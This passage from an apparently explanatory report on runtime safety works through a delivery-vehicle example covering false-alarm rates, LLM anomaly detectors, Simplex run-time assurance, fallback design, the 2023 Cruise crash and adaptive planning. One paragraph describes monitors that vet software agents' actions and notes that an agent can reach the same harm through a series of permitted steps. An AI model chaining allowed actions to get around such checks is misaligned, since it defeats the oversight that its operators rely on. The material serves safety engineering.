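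The team can instead require several flagged checks in a row. Perez and colleagues use a requirements language with a condition for this, `persisted(n, p)`, which becomes true when *p* has held for the previous *n* steps and the current one. With *n* = 2, the vehicle needs three flagged checks.

Suppose each unexpected situation lasts ten seconds, so that one begins about every 278 hours. The table counts repeated alarms about the same situation as one, so the share in its first row is lower than one in 1,000. In the last row, a false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, for example because the same puddle stays in view.

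| Alarm rule | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged check | 36 an hour | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three in a row, independent errors | One every 280 hours | About half |
| Three in a row, persistent errors | About 3 an hour | 1 in 800 |

The improvement is very large if errors are independent, but most of it disappears if they persist. Real camera errors are probably closer to the last row, so the team should measure how long false alarms last before relying on the calculation. Combining different evidence, such as a second camera angle or a different type of sensor, may work better.

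Waiting for the third check also delays the alarm by 2 seconds after the first check, and the vehicle can travel 4 metres in that time. A situation that lasts only one second never triggers the alarm. The team should not use this rule for the separation distance, because a single violation could injure someone.

### Language models as anomaly detectors

A scene can be unusual even when every object in it is familiar, as when a truck carries traffic lights that are switched off. A language model may encode the knowledge that such lights don't control traffic, even if the vehicle has never encountered them. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge in two stages.

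In the first stage, an object detector describes the camera image in words. A language model then turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The monitor compares this embedding with stored ones from earlier normal scenes and raises an alarm if its difference from even the closest ones exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for normal scenes and suggest conformal prediction as a future improvement. After an alarm, a larger language model judges whether the scene is dangerous enough to require a fallback.

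They tested the first stage on simulated driving scenes based on documented failures of self-driving cars. The table also includes CLIP, which makes embeddings directly from images, and two GPT-4 versions that judged each scene themselves.

| Detector | Abnormal scenes detected | Normal scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, from a description | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, from the image, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
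| MPNet embeddings (110 million parameters) | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings (7 billion parameters) | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings, calibrated on other routes | 99% | 57% |

Mistral's result looks best, but the simulator gave both it and MPNet perfect lists of objects. A real object detector may miss the one object that matters, and the language model can't identify an object that isn't on its list. At one check a second, even a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 180 false alarms an hour.

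The last row shows what happens when exchangeability fails. For the 5% result, the researchers calibrated on normal scenes that included routes where they had also placed abnormal objects. When they calibrated only on other routes, CLIP flagged 57% of normal scenes because the streets looked slightly different. The delivery vehicle's team should therefore test its detector in a part of the yard not used for calibration.

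More recordings help mainly if they are varied. In separate tests with written scene descriptions, accuracy rose steadily with the share of normal concepts that the stored scenes covered, while adding scenes at random brought smaller and smaller gains. For the yard, recording one day with a scaffolding delivery would probably help more than recording another hundred dry afternoons.

The delays differ even more than the detection rates. On a small computer suitable for a drone, MPNet took an average of 0.028 seconds and Mistral took 0.32. When the researchers queried larger models over the internet and let them reason step by step, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9. At 2 m/s, the delivery vehicle would travel 6 centimetres before MPNet finished and 38 metres before GPT-4 did.

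A slow model can still be useful for checking alarms from a fast detector. In a test with descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. At those rates, it would cut the false alarms in the base-rate example from 36 to 3.6 an hour, and about one in 115 of the remaining alarms would be real. It would also dismiss about a tenth of the real alarms. In a trial with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast detector, and the slow model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, correctly let the drone land as planned.

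*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tested how well three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, could judge from images or video whether a robot was succeeding at tasks such as closing a box. GPT-4o was the most reliable, while the others had trouble describing the robot's progress. In one case, a model that had not seen the starting position, with the lids open, could not identify the lids and declared failure only because the time limit had passed. A separate check of whether the robot's movements were consistent caught 99% of erratic failures, so the researchers used the vision-language model mainly to detect failures in which the robot moved smoothly but made no progress.

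These models are old, and newer ones may judge scenes better. But recent research also supports using detectors that need less computation and sit inside the robot's own network. The monitor in *Progress Probes P²* ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than an external foundation model and detected failures at least about as well as the methods it was compared with. Seligmann and colleagues report that their two detectors often outperformed ones that needed much more computation. They also propose a measure that includes detection time, since even an accurate alarm can't prevent a collision that has already happened.

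For the delivery vehicle, this suggests running a small detector on every image and querying a large model only when there is time. An answer that takes 19 seconds is far too slow while the vehicle is approaching the grey dust cover at 2 m/s, but fast enough once it has stopped 4 metres away.

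## Switching to a safe fallback

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has a safe way to respond. The delivery vehicle's driving agent is too complicated to prove safe and may have caused the problem, so the vehicle needs a second means of control that doesn't depend on the agent. Run-time assurance provides this with a trusted monitor that hands control from an untrusted component to a simpler trusted one. Engineers have thoroughly verified the trusted parts but not the untrusted one, often because they can't.

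### A monitor, two controllers and a switch

In the delivery vehicle, the process could run ten times a second:

1. The driving agent, which is untrusted, proposes a command, such as "continue at 2 m/s".
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest object ahead. It calculates whether the trusted controller could still stop in time if the vehicle followed this command until the next check.
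3. If it could, the switch lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the switch gives control to the trusted controller, which can do nothing except brake.
5. The trusted controller keeps control until a stated condition for switching back holds.

The monitor's check doesn't depend on why the agent proposed a dangerous command, so it covers a software bug, a misread image and an object that nobody thought of. But the monitor has to act before the danger is obvious. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. No controller can prevent the crash, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. They therefore count a state as safe only if it breaks no rule now and the trusted controller can avoid breaking one later.

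The best-known early example of this approach is the Simplex architecture. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper presents it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Sha illustrated the principle with a sorting example, in which a fast, complicated program sorts a list and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but verified program sorts the list again. Vehicles are harder because they can't undo a movement, so the monitor has to check a command before the vehicle carries it out.

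According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that a simple, reliable core matters more than several different versions of a component. The Boeing 777 follows this principle. *Certified Control* (2021) describes how the plane's main flight controller works alongside a secondary one, which is based on the older 747's control laws and keeps the plane within the limits of that simpler design.

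Sifakis and Harel describe Simplex as a design that shuts the system down after detecting a hazard, and contrast it with newer designs that later return control to the untrusted part. But Crenshaw and *Certified Control* both describe Simplex as switching between two working controllers, so the newer designs may differ less from Simplex than Sifakis and Harel suggest.

This design lets the team replace the driving agent every month without verifying the monitor and the trusted controller again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that designers still need some confidence in the main controller. The trusted parts also depend on their sensors. If the delivery vehicle's monitor uses a laser scanner mounted at knee height, it will not detect an open pit, however carefully the team has verified its code.

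### Calculating the switching distance

Suppose the trusted controller has its own brake, which still works if the main brakes fail but slows the vehicle at only 1 m/s² on a dry floor. The monitor doesn't have to recognise objects, so the delay before braking is 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for the driving agent. The 0.3 seconds includes the wait for the next check and the time the brake takes to engage.

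At speed *v*, the vehicle travels *vτ* during a delay *τ*. If it then slows by *b* every second, it stops after *v/b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*b*). The switching distance is therefore

*d = vτ + v²/(2b)*

At 2 m/s, this gives 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 metres. A wet floor that halves the deceleration doubles the second term to 4 metres, so the total distance becomes 4.6 metres.

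| Speed | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.6 m | 2.7 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.6 m | 4.6 m |

If the team sets the switch at 2.6 metres and the floor is wet, the vehicle travels 0.6 metres before it brakes. It then needs 4 metres to stop but has only 2, so it hits the object at 1.4 m/s, with half its original kinetic energy. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, describes a similar problem with physical failures, which can change how a system moves so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

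The vehicle can detect a puddle only by braking on it, so the monitor must be set for the worst braking that the operating limits allow. It must therefore switch to the fallback at 4.6 metres, even on dry days.

Switching at 4.6 metres causes needless stops on a dry floor. Suppose that 40 times a day the vehicle drives towards a wall or a parked machine at 2 m/s and turns away when it is 3.5 metres away. If the switch is set at 2.6 metres, the monitor never intervenes. At 4.6 metres it intervenes every time, and at 30 seconds per stop the vehicle loses 20 minutes a day. If 200 working days a year are dry, that makes 8,000 stops a year when the vehicle could have stopped in time anyway.

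The team could limit the speed to 1.47 m/s so that the vehicle can stop within 2.6 metres even on a wet floor, but every trip would take about 36% longer. It could also use the longer distance only when a sensor detects rain, but that would not help with a spilled bucket of water.

Replacing the switch with a filter may work better. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the main controller's command. At 3.5 metres from the wall, such a filter would let the delivery vehicle continue at up to 1.73 m/s, so in most of the 40 cases where it stopped, it would only slow slightly. The Robotarium, a group of small robots that people can use remotely, has a filter of this type. Filters usually need more computation than a switch, and they add complexity to the part of the system that engineers have to trust.

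All these distances are for stationary objects. A person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s covers another 3.45 metres while the trusted brake stops it on a dry floor, so the vehicle would need 6.05 metres, or 11.05 on a wet floor. With the main brakes it needs only 4.875 metres. The team has to decide whether the trusted brake must also protect someone who walks towards the vehicle just as the driving agent fails. If it must, the vehicle will have to drive much more slowly near people.

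For more complicated machines, engineers often can't write a formula for the safe states. The monitor can instead simulate the trusted controller's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. Such a simulation is easy to update when conditions change, but its errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses run-time checks so that engineers don't have to prove the backup controller safe in advance, and even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. Engineers then have to trust the checks and the model behind them instead of the backup controller.

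### Handing control back

The simplest rule returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design. In the delivery vehicle, the trusted brake might slow the vehicle a little, shortening its stopping distance, and the switch would return control to the driving agent. If the agent's target speed were still 2 m/s, it would accelerate until the monitor intervened again. This repeated switching wears out the brakes and may throw the package off.

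A latched design keeps the trusted controller in charge until a separate condition holds. For example, the vehicle might have to stop and have a metre more free space than it needs. After a serious event, the design can require a person to inspect the vehicle and release it.

Sifakis and Harel want the monitor to return control once it diagnoses that the untrusted system has recovered. A monitor that measures only speed and distance can't make that diagnosis. If the driving agent has a wrong map, it may head for the same wall every time it regains control. The team could therefore require the vehicle to wait for its supervisor after the monitor intervenes three times in ten minutes.

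### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used run-time assurance in American F-16s since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

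The system continually predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when the predicted path would come within a safety margin of the ground. On the F-16 it always uses the same manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

Its designers paid a lot of attention to needless interventions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an intervention would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time. One pilot said that a single false intervention would probably make pilots turn the system off.

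The requirements ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their totals don't include its failures or needless interventions. Still, incidents such as the one in 2016 are strong evidence that it saves lives. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving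 automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that work to expand and upgrade it continues.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than the delivery vehicle's monitor because the ground doesn't move and the system stores a map of it. The aircraft also usually has a conscious pilot who can override a bad recovery. A vehicle with nobody on board needs another way to detect that its fallback is making things worse.

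### Choosing a fallback

The delivery vehicle's trusted controller can only stop. Other systems need to do more, and each additional action depends on more things still working.

| Fallback | What it depends on | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | Brakes | On a fire route or a railway crossing |
| Pull over | Steering, and knowing what is around and under the vehicle | After a collision |
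| Return home | Enough energy and a clear way back | When a rockfall has closed the route |
| Spacecraft safe mode | Power, control of the craft's direction, and time to wait | During an engine burn that it must finish |
| Continue with reduced function | Knowing which parts still work | When the damage is worse than the system has detected |

Stopping is a good default for a slow ground vehicle. On a busy road, where another car might hit a stationary one, pulling over is usually better, but the vehicle has to move safely after something has already gone wrong. Returning home suits the mine-inspection drone in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, but it still involves flying. Flying too close to the mine's walls is a hazard, and an accident could at worst cause a fire or an explosion.

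In safe mode, a spacecraft suspends its mission, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. This usually works because little changes around the spacecraft for hours or days. But if it stops an engine burn meant to put it into orbit around another planet, it may fly past the planet, so continuing the burn with a spare computer or a second engine can be safer.

Some systems have no safe resting state. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can fly in a circle known to be clear. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 71 metres. The drone will eventually run out of fuel, so circling only gives it time to find a landing place.

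A spacecraft near another one can use a repeating path that needs no fuel. In the standard simplified model, a craft with the right relative velocity drifts around its neighbour in an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If *b* is half the width, the positions on this path satisfy

*x² + y²/4 = b²*

where *x* and *y* are the distances from the neighbour across and along the ellipse. The craft never comes closer than *b*. If it must stay at least 100 metres away, an ellipse 200 metres wide and 400 metres long is just large enough. A small disturbance can push the craft off this path, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend a controller that steers it back.

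The same idea applies to software agents, which can also take actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. A separate program can check an agent's proposed action against explicit rules before the agent carries it out. In *AgentSpec* (2025), the program can allow the action, block it or ask a person. *AIR* (2026) also uses a language model to write new rules after an incident. Blocking an action can be harmful for the same reason as stopping in place. For example, an agent might withdraw money from one account and then be blocked from paying it into another. The rules also protect only against the actions they cover, so an agent may cause the same harm through a series of permitted steps.

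### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The driverless car was empty and belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

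The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

The car's fallback was to pull over and reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk. The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been much safer for the woman than pulling over.

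The engineering consultancy Exponent found no hardware or software that failed to work as designed. It identified three errors in how the car assessed its situation, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It classified the crash as a side impact, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

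A different monitor limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin. The monitor couldn't recognize a trapped person, but it detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The car also started its first response too late. If it had braked as soon as the woman entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, it would have avoided hitting her. It didn't send the command to brake until 0.25 seconds before the impact.

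Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified even if the car blocks traffic. In this crash, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise for blocking streets may have influenced the design, though the investigations did not establish this. He also warns that the reports were partly redacted and probably present Cruise as favorably as possible.

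California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise (2024) later filed a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with another state regulator. The firm found that staff had tried to show officials a video of the whole crash, but had connection problems in several meetings and did not point out the dragging. It did not find that staff had intended to mislead regulators.

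In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

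The delivery vehicle's team can therefore make the vehicle stop whenever its bumper touches anything unexpectedly, and keep it there until a person has looked underneath and released it. A vehicle that bumps into an empty bin at night may have to wait until morning, but if it has stopped on the fire route, somebody has to come at once.

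## Adapting plans and goals during operation

A vehicle that stops and waits for someone to release it is usually safe, but it can't make deliveries while it waits. To keep working after an unexpected event, it has to adapt, which means changing its own plans, goals or structure during operation. Suppose the delivery vehicle sets off for bay 4 at 11:50 with a package due at noon, and finds scaffolding blocking the lane. It has to work out whether another route would get it there on time and, if not, what to do with the package.

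### The MAPE-K loop

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM proposed computer systems that manage themselves, because administrators could no longer keep up with the complexity of existing ones. Each part of such a system has a manager that repeatedly monitors the part, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it, using knowledge shared across all four steps. This loop is called MAPE-K, after the initials of monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

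In the delivery vehicle, this loop would supervise the ordinary driving software. At 11:52 the monitoring step reports that the vehicle has been stopped at an obstacle for 30 seconds. The analysis step looks up the noon deadline in the shared knowledge and finds that the vehicle will miss it on its current route. The planning step compares the available changes and selects the route through the north gate, which takes six minutes. The execution step sends the route to the driving agent and marks the lane as closed on the map so the next delivery avoids it.

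MAPE-K divides adaptation into steps but does not specify how to carry them out. The planning step, for example, could be a table with three entries or a large optimisation program.

### The belief-desire-intention agent

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. In software, beliefs are the agent's stored data about the world, desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to, along with its plans for them. The plans usually come from a library. Each has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps:

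- When the route is blocked, if another route arrives in time, take it.
- When the route is blocked, if no other route arrives in time, tell the recipient and take the fastest one.
- When the destination closes, take the package to the nearest covered bay and tell the recipient.

The scaffolding triggers the first plan, and the vehicle heads for the north gate. On the way, a radio message adds the belief that bay 4 has closed. The agent drops its intention to deliver there, which is now impossible. It is still responsible for the package, so it follows the third plan and drives to bay 5. A MAPE-K loop could do the same if its designers included a rule for replacing destinations, but a BDI agent reviews its goals as part of its normal cycle.

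Designers have to decide how often the agent reconsiders its intentions. A vehicle that reconsiders after every new belief may turn round whenever somebody steps into the lane, while one that reconsiders only after finishing a plan will drive all the way to a closed bay. A reasonable compromise is to reconsider only when a new belief contradicts a condition of the current plan.

### Choosing and combining the two designs

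*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes the MAPE-K and BDI designs as complementary and gives four ways to combine them. MAPE-K keeps a system within a stable and safe range, and its logs show which step led to a change. BDI suits a system that chooses among goals, and people can read the system's beliefs, goals and plans as reasons for what it did.

| Combination | In the delivery vehicle |
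|---|---|
| A BDI agent does the analysis and planning in the loop | The loop reports the scaffolding, and the agent weighs punctuality against battery charge |
| The loop supervises a BDI agent | When the gripper motor fails, the loop removes every plan that uses it |
| A BDI agent switches between several loops | The agent selects a normal or a frost mode, and each mode's loop keeps speed within that mode's limits |
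| A BDI agent acts as a separate safety system | The agent blocks a learned controller's command to enter the closed lane |

Researchers have demonstrated the first combination on SUAVE, a test system for underwater pipeline inspection. The last one needs care because an agent with a large plan library is much harder to verify than a controller that can only brake.

The report recommends starting with a planner, a safety layer and a MAPE-K supervisor, and adding a BDI agent when the system has to manage goals for a whole mission and explain its choices. It also advises logging both the MAPE-K loop's data and the agent's deliberations. This advice is based on discussion and case studies, without a measured comparison of the two designs. The report notes that other designs, such as behaviour trees, may suit some systems better. A delivery vehicle with one job and a few alternative routes probably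 needs only the MAPE-K loop, but a BDI agent becomes worth the effort once the vehicle has several duties that can conflict.

### Skills that need preparation

Either design can use only what the vehicle has on board or can reach by radio. Marron and colleagues propose several skills for dealing with unexpected events, and each needs something the team must install beforehand.

| Skill | What the delivery vehicle needs in advance |
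|---|---|
| Probing an unknown object | A raised camera, a force sensor in the bumper, access to the yard's security cameras |
| Noticing that an action keeps failing | A log of states, actions and results, and a rule for when two states count as the same |
| Keeping alternative plans ready | A map with other routes, spare battery charge, permission to use other bays |
| Knowing its own sensors and actuators | A register of components that every program on board can use, with self-tests |
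| Learning from experience | Storage for past events and their outcomes, and a link to other vehicles |

Probing may need more equipment than ordinary deliveries do, so the time it saves has to justify the cost. Suppose objects block the vehicle 50 times a year and the supervisor takes 15 minutes to arrive each time, for a total of 750 minutes of waiting. If the vehicle first probes each object for 90 seconds and this solves 30 of the 50 cases, the total falls to 375 minutes. Saving about six hours a year might justify connecting the vehicle to the existing yard cameras, but probably not buying a robotic arm.

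Repeating a failed action is sometimes right. Suppose the gripper succeeds in 60% of ordinary attempts, but one package in ten is strapped to its pallet and will never come loose. The probability that the package is strapped down is 22% after one failed attempt, 41% after two and 63% after three, so the vehicle should try something else after the third. It also has to notice when the situation has changed. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot may fail to notice that an object has fallen off the table and keep trying to pick it up.

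The register of components matters because one onboard program may have information that another needs. Marron and colleagues mention a robot at a 2015 DARPA competition that apparently tried to step out of a moving vehicle, began to shake and fell. They suggest that sensing the movement or the shaking could have prevented the fall. In the delivery vehicle, a register would let the planner use the gripper's camera to look behind a box, although the team installed it only for gripping.

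Learning can help a whole fleet. If one car shares a record of how an unfamiliar farm machine moves, another car may better handle its first encounter with one. But a vehicle can also learn to avoid something for too long. If the delivery vehicle stops using the lane after finding scaffolding there, it will never discover that the scaffolding has gone. It should try the lane again from time to time, or ask the yard office.

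### Weakening a requirement within limits

Sometimes no available plan meets the requirements. The RELAX language lets designers mark which requirements the system may relax, but the system still has to decide by how much. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) gives each such requirement an ideal value and a minimum acceptable one. A model predicts the results of possible actions over the next few seconds. A solver then relaxes the requirement just enough that some sequence of actions can satisfy it, and when conditions improve, it restores as much of the requirement as it can.

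Suppose the delivery vehicle should ideally finish each delivery within 10 minutes and must finish within 25. A 900-metre trip takes 7.5 minutes at 2 m/s. If the surface limits the vehicle to 1 m/s, the trip takes 15 minutes, so the vehicle weakens the 10-minute requirement only to 15 minutes. At 0.5 m/s the trip would take 30 minutes, which exceeds the 25-minute limit, so the vehicle has to cancel the delivery.

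Chu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. In murky water it has to get close to the pipeline again within 5 seconds, or at worst 15, and it needs at least 100 newtons of thrust, or at worst 50. Over 100 random scenarios with poor visibility and thruster failures, the vehicle inspected 86 metres of pipeline on average with their method, compared with 50 metres with an existing one. Their method's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 37 metres against 23.

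The existing method used fixed actions, such as diving a set distance, whereas the new one planned its actions and adjusted the requirements. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from each change. The simulation's model left out water currents. The extra computation took an average of 0.35 seconds of each 0.5-second control cycle, so a harder problem could easily make it overrun the cycle.

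### Rewriting a failed assumption

Changing a number doesn't help if the specification rests on a false assumption. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) presents a method that rewrites the assumption to fit what happened, then checks whether any controller can still satisfy the specification. If none can, the method weakens the system's guarantees as little as possible.

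One example in the new paper is a controller that gives two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. Its designers assumed that nobody would ever lock the connection. When somebody did, an earlier repair method dropped that assumption, along with the guarantee that no device gets access while the connection is locked. The paper shows that the controller can keep all its guarantees by assuming only that the connection always becomes available again eventually. For the delivery vehicle, "the north gate is always open" would become "the north gate always opens again eventually". The vehicle could still guarantee that it never drives at a closed gate and that it eventually delivers.

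The new method kept the original guarantees in all five case studies, whereas simply deleting formulas weakened the guarantees in three. But no finite observation can contradict an assumption that something will "eventually" happen. If the factory has bricked up the gate, the vehicle could wait there forever without seeing any evidence against its new assumption.

The search is also slow. For a mine pump controller, it went through 4,571 candidate specifications to produce one result. Georgescu and colleagues say engineers can therefore use the method only in advance, by predicting failures and preparing a specification for each. For now, the method can help with a closed gate only if someone anticipated it.

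### How far outside its design a system can go

The vehicle's responses so far all come from a set that its designers provided. Some kinds of adaptation reach further than others.

| What the vehicle changes | Example | What designers must have provided |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice from a list | Takes the north gate | The option |
| The value of a known quantity | Learns that the gate now takes 40 seconds to open | The quantity |
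| The order of known actions | Puts the package down, clears the lane with its gripper, picks the package up again | The actions and their effects |
| Its concepts or actions | Forms a concept of scaffolding, or writes a new gripping routine | A way to represent and test new ones |

A planner can already do things that nobody specifically designed. With 12 possible actions, there are 248,832 five-action sequences, and no engineer has looked at them all. But if none of the 12 actions can open a latch, no sequence will get the vehicle through a latched gate.

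### Monopoly with secret rule changes

SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme on open-ended environments, tested how well AI agents adapt to novelty. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), some teams built the tests and others built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate novelties. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* describes a test that used Monopoly. The evaluators kept their novelties secret and scored agents on detecting them and on the change in their win rate.

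*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) describes an agent that predicts the state of the game and compares its prediction with what happens. For example, it has 500 dollars and pays a fine to leave jail. It expects the fine to be 50 dollars, which would leave 450, but it has 477 left. It then tries every fine from 1 to 500 dollars in its model of the rules and finds that only 23 fits, so it updates the rule and uses it to plan. The developers had already told the agent that a fine exists, so it only had to find the new value.

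Outside evaluators tested the agent on more than 60 novelties in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games, and one novelty appeared partway through each tournament. The agent detected the novelty in every trial without a false alarm, except in the hardest group of changes to relations, where it missed 20%. One of these changes appeared only when a player owned all the green properties, which the agent might never do because they are expensive. The delivery vehicle could likewise miss a change at a gate it never uses, so the team should occasionally send it along its alternative routes.

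In the developers' own tests, the agent won 82% to 90% of games with the novelty-handling component and 68% to 76% without it. The agent still won most games without the component because many of the novelties hardly affected its strategy.

Another Monopoly agent did worse, and its results show which changes were hardest. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation in which the agent played against three others. Without novelty, it won 76% of games. The ranges below cover three levels of difficulty.

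| Type of novelty | Novelties detected | Games won at the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute (a changed property) | 75–90% | 62% |
| Class (a new kind of element) | 40–48% | 29% |
| Representation (a changed form) | 32–52% | 82% |

At the hardest level of class novelty, the agent's win rate was little better than the 25% expected for each of four equal players. The best competing agent won 43%, so part of the drop was specific to this agent. The representation results show that an agent can miss most changes and still win. The number of novelties a system detects is therefore a poor measure of how well it copes, unless evaluators also measure the harm done by the ones it misses.

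Monopoly is also much easier to observe than a factory yard. The game software gives the agent the exact state of the board, whereas the vehicle has to work out from camera images whether the gate is open.

### Language models that replan for robots

A language model may have learned what scaffolding is and may write code for an action that nobody programmed. In *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote the control code for a simulated robot arm. About ten times during each task, the model received new camera images and the result of its previous code, then wrote a new version. In a comparison condition, it wrote the code only once, at the start.

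| Tasks | One version of the code | Rewritten during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects (10) | 1 succeeded | 6 succeeded |
| Kitchen (30) | 1 | 10 |
| Living room (17) | 0 | 4 |
| All (57) | 2 (3.5%) | 20 (35.1%) |

Rewriting clearly helped overall, though each task ran only once. The paper claims that the confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the three groups, but this seems wrong, because the intervals it uses run from 31% to 83% for 6 successes out of 10 and from 2% to 40% for 1 out of 10. In a larger set of recorded runs, the arm recovered from only 27% of failed grasps.

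The simulator also supplied the exact positions of objects, which a real robot has to estimate. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) tested language-model plans on a real robot with ten household tasks. In the three execution failures the paper illustrates, the plan was valid, but the robot failed to recognise an object or a person, or estimated its own position incorrectly.

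A robot also has to notice when it has failed, or it won't replan. *From Language to Action* (2026) found that language models sometimes treated unfinished tasks as complete. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that a robot that makes this mistake won't ask for help either. A written record can help a robot recover from a failure it has detected. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot recorded that it had not secured an object, reopened its gripper and tried again. Without such notes, it could remain stuck until time ran out. The evidence for this benefit comes from selected logs, not from a measured recovery rate.

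These methods are useful only when there is enough time to run them. In VLCP, the median time for one rewrite was 18.8 seconds, so ten rewrites take about three minutes. In *From Language to Action*, Claude 4 Sonnet completed every simulated task but took 30 to 150 seconds per request. Newer models may be faster. Such replanning suits the delivery vehicle only once it has stopped, as do the slow checks on alarms.

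*When Successful Strategies Fail*, the largest recent test of adaptation to hidden changes, used software agents. It started from tasks that a model had solved at the command line, then changed something the solution relied on, for example by making a folder read-only. The researchers kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked. They gave seven models the original and changed tasks without mentioning the change. Average success fell from 84% to 53% on one set of 140 pairs, from 64% to 38% on a second set, and from 56% to 40% on a third.

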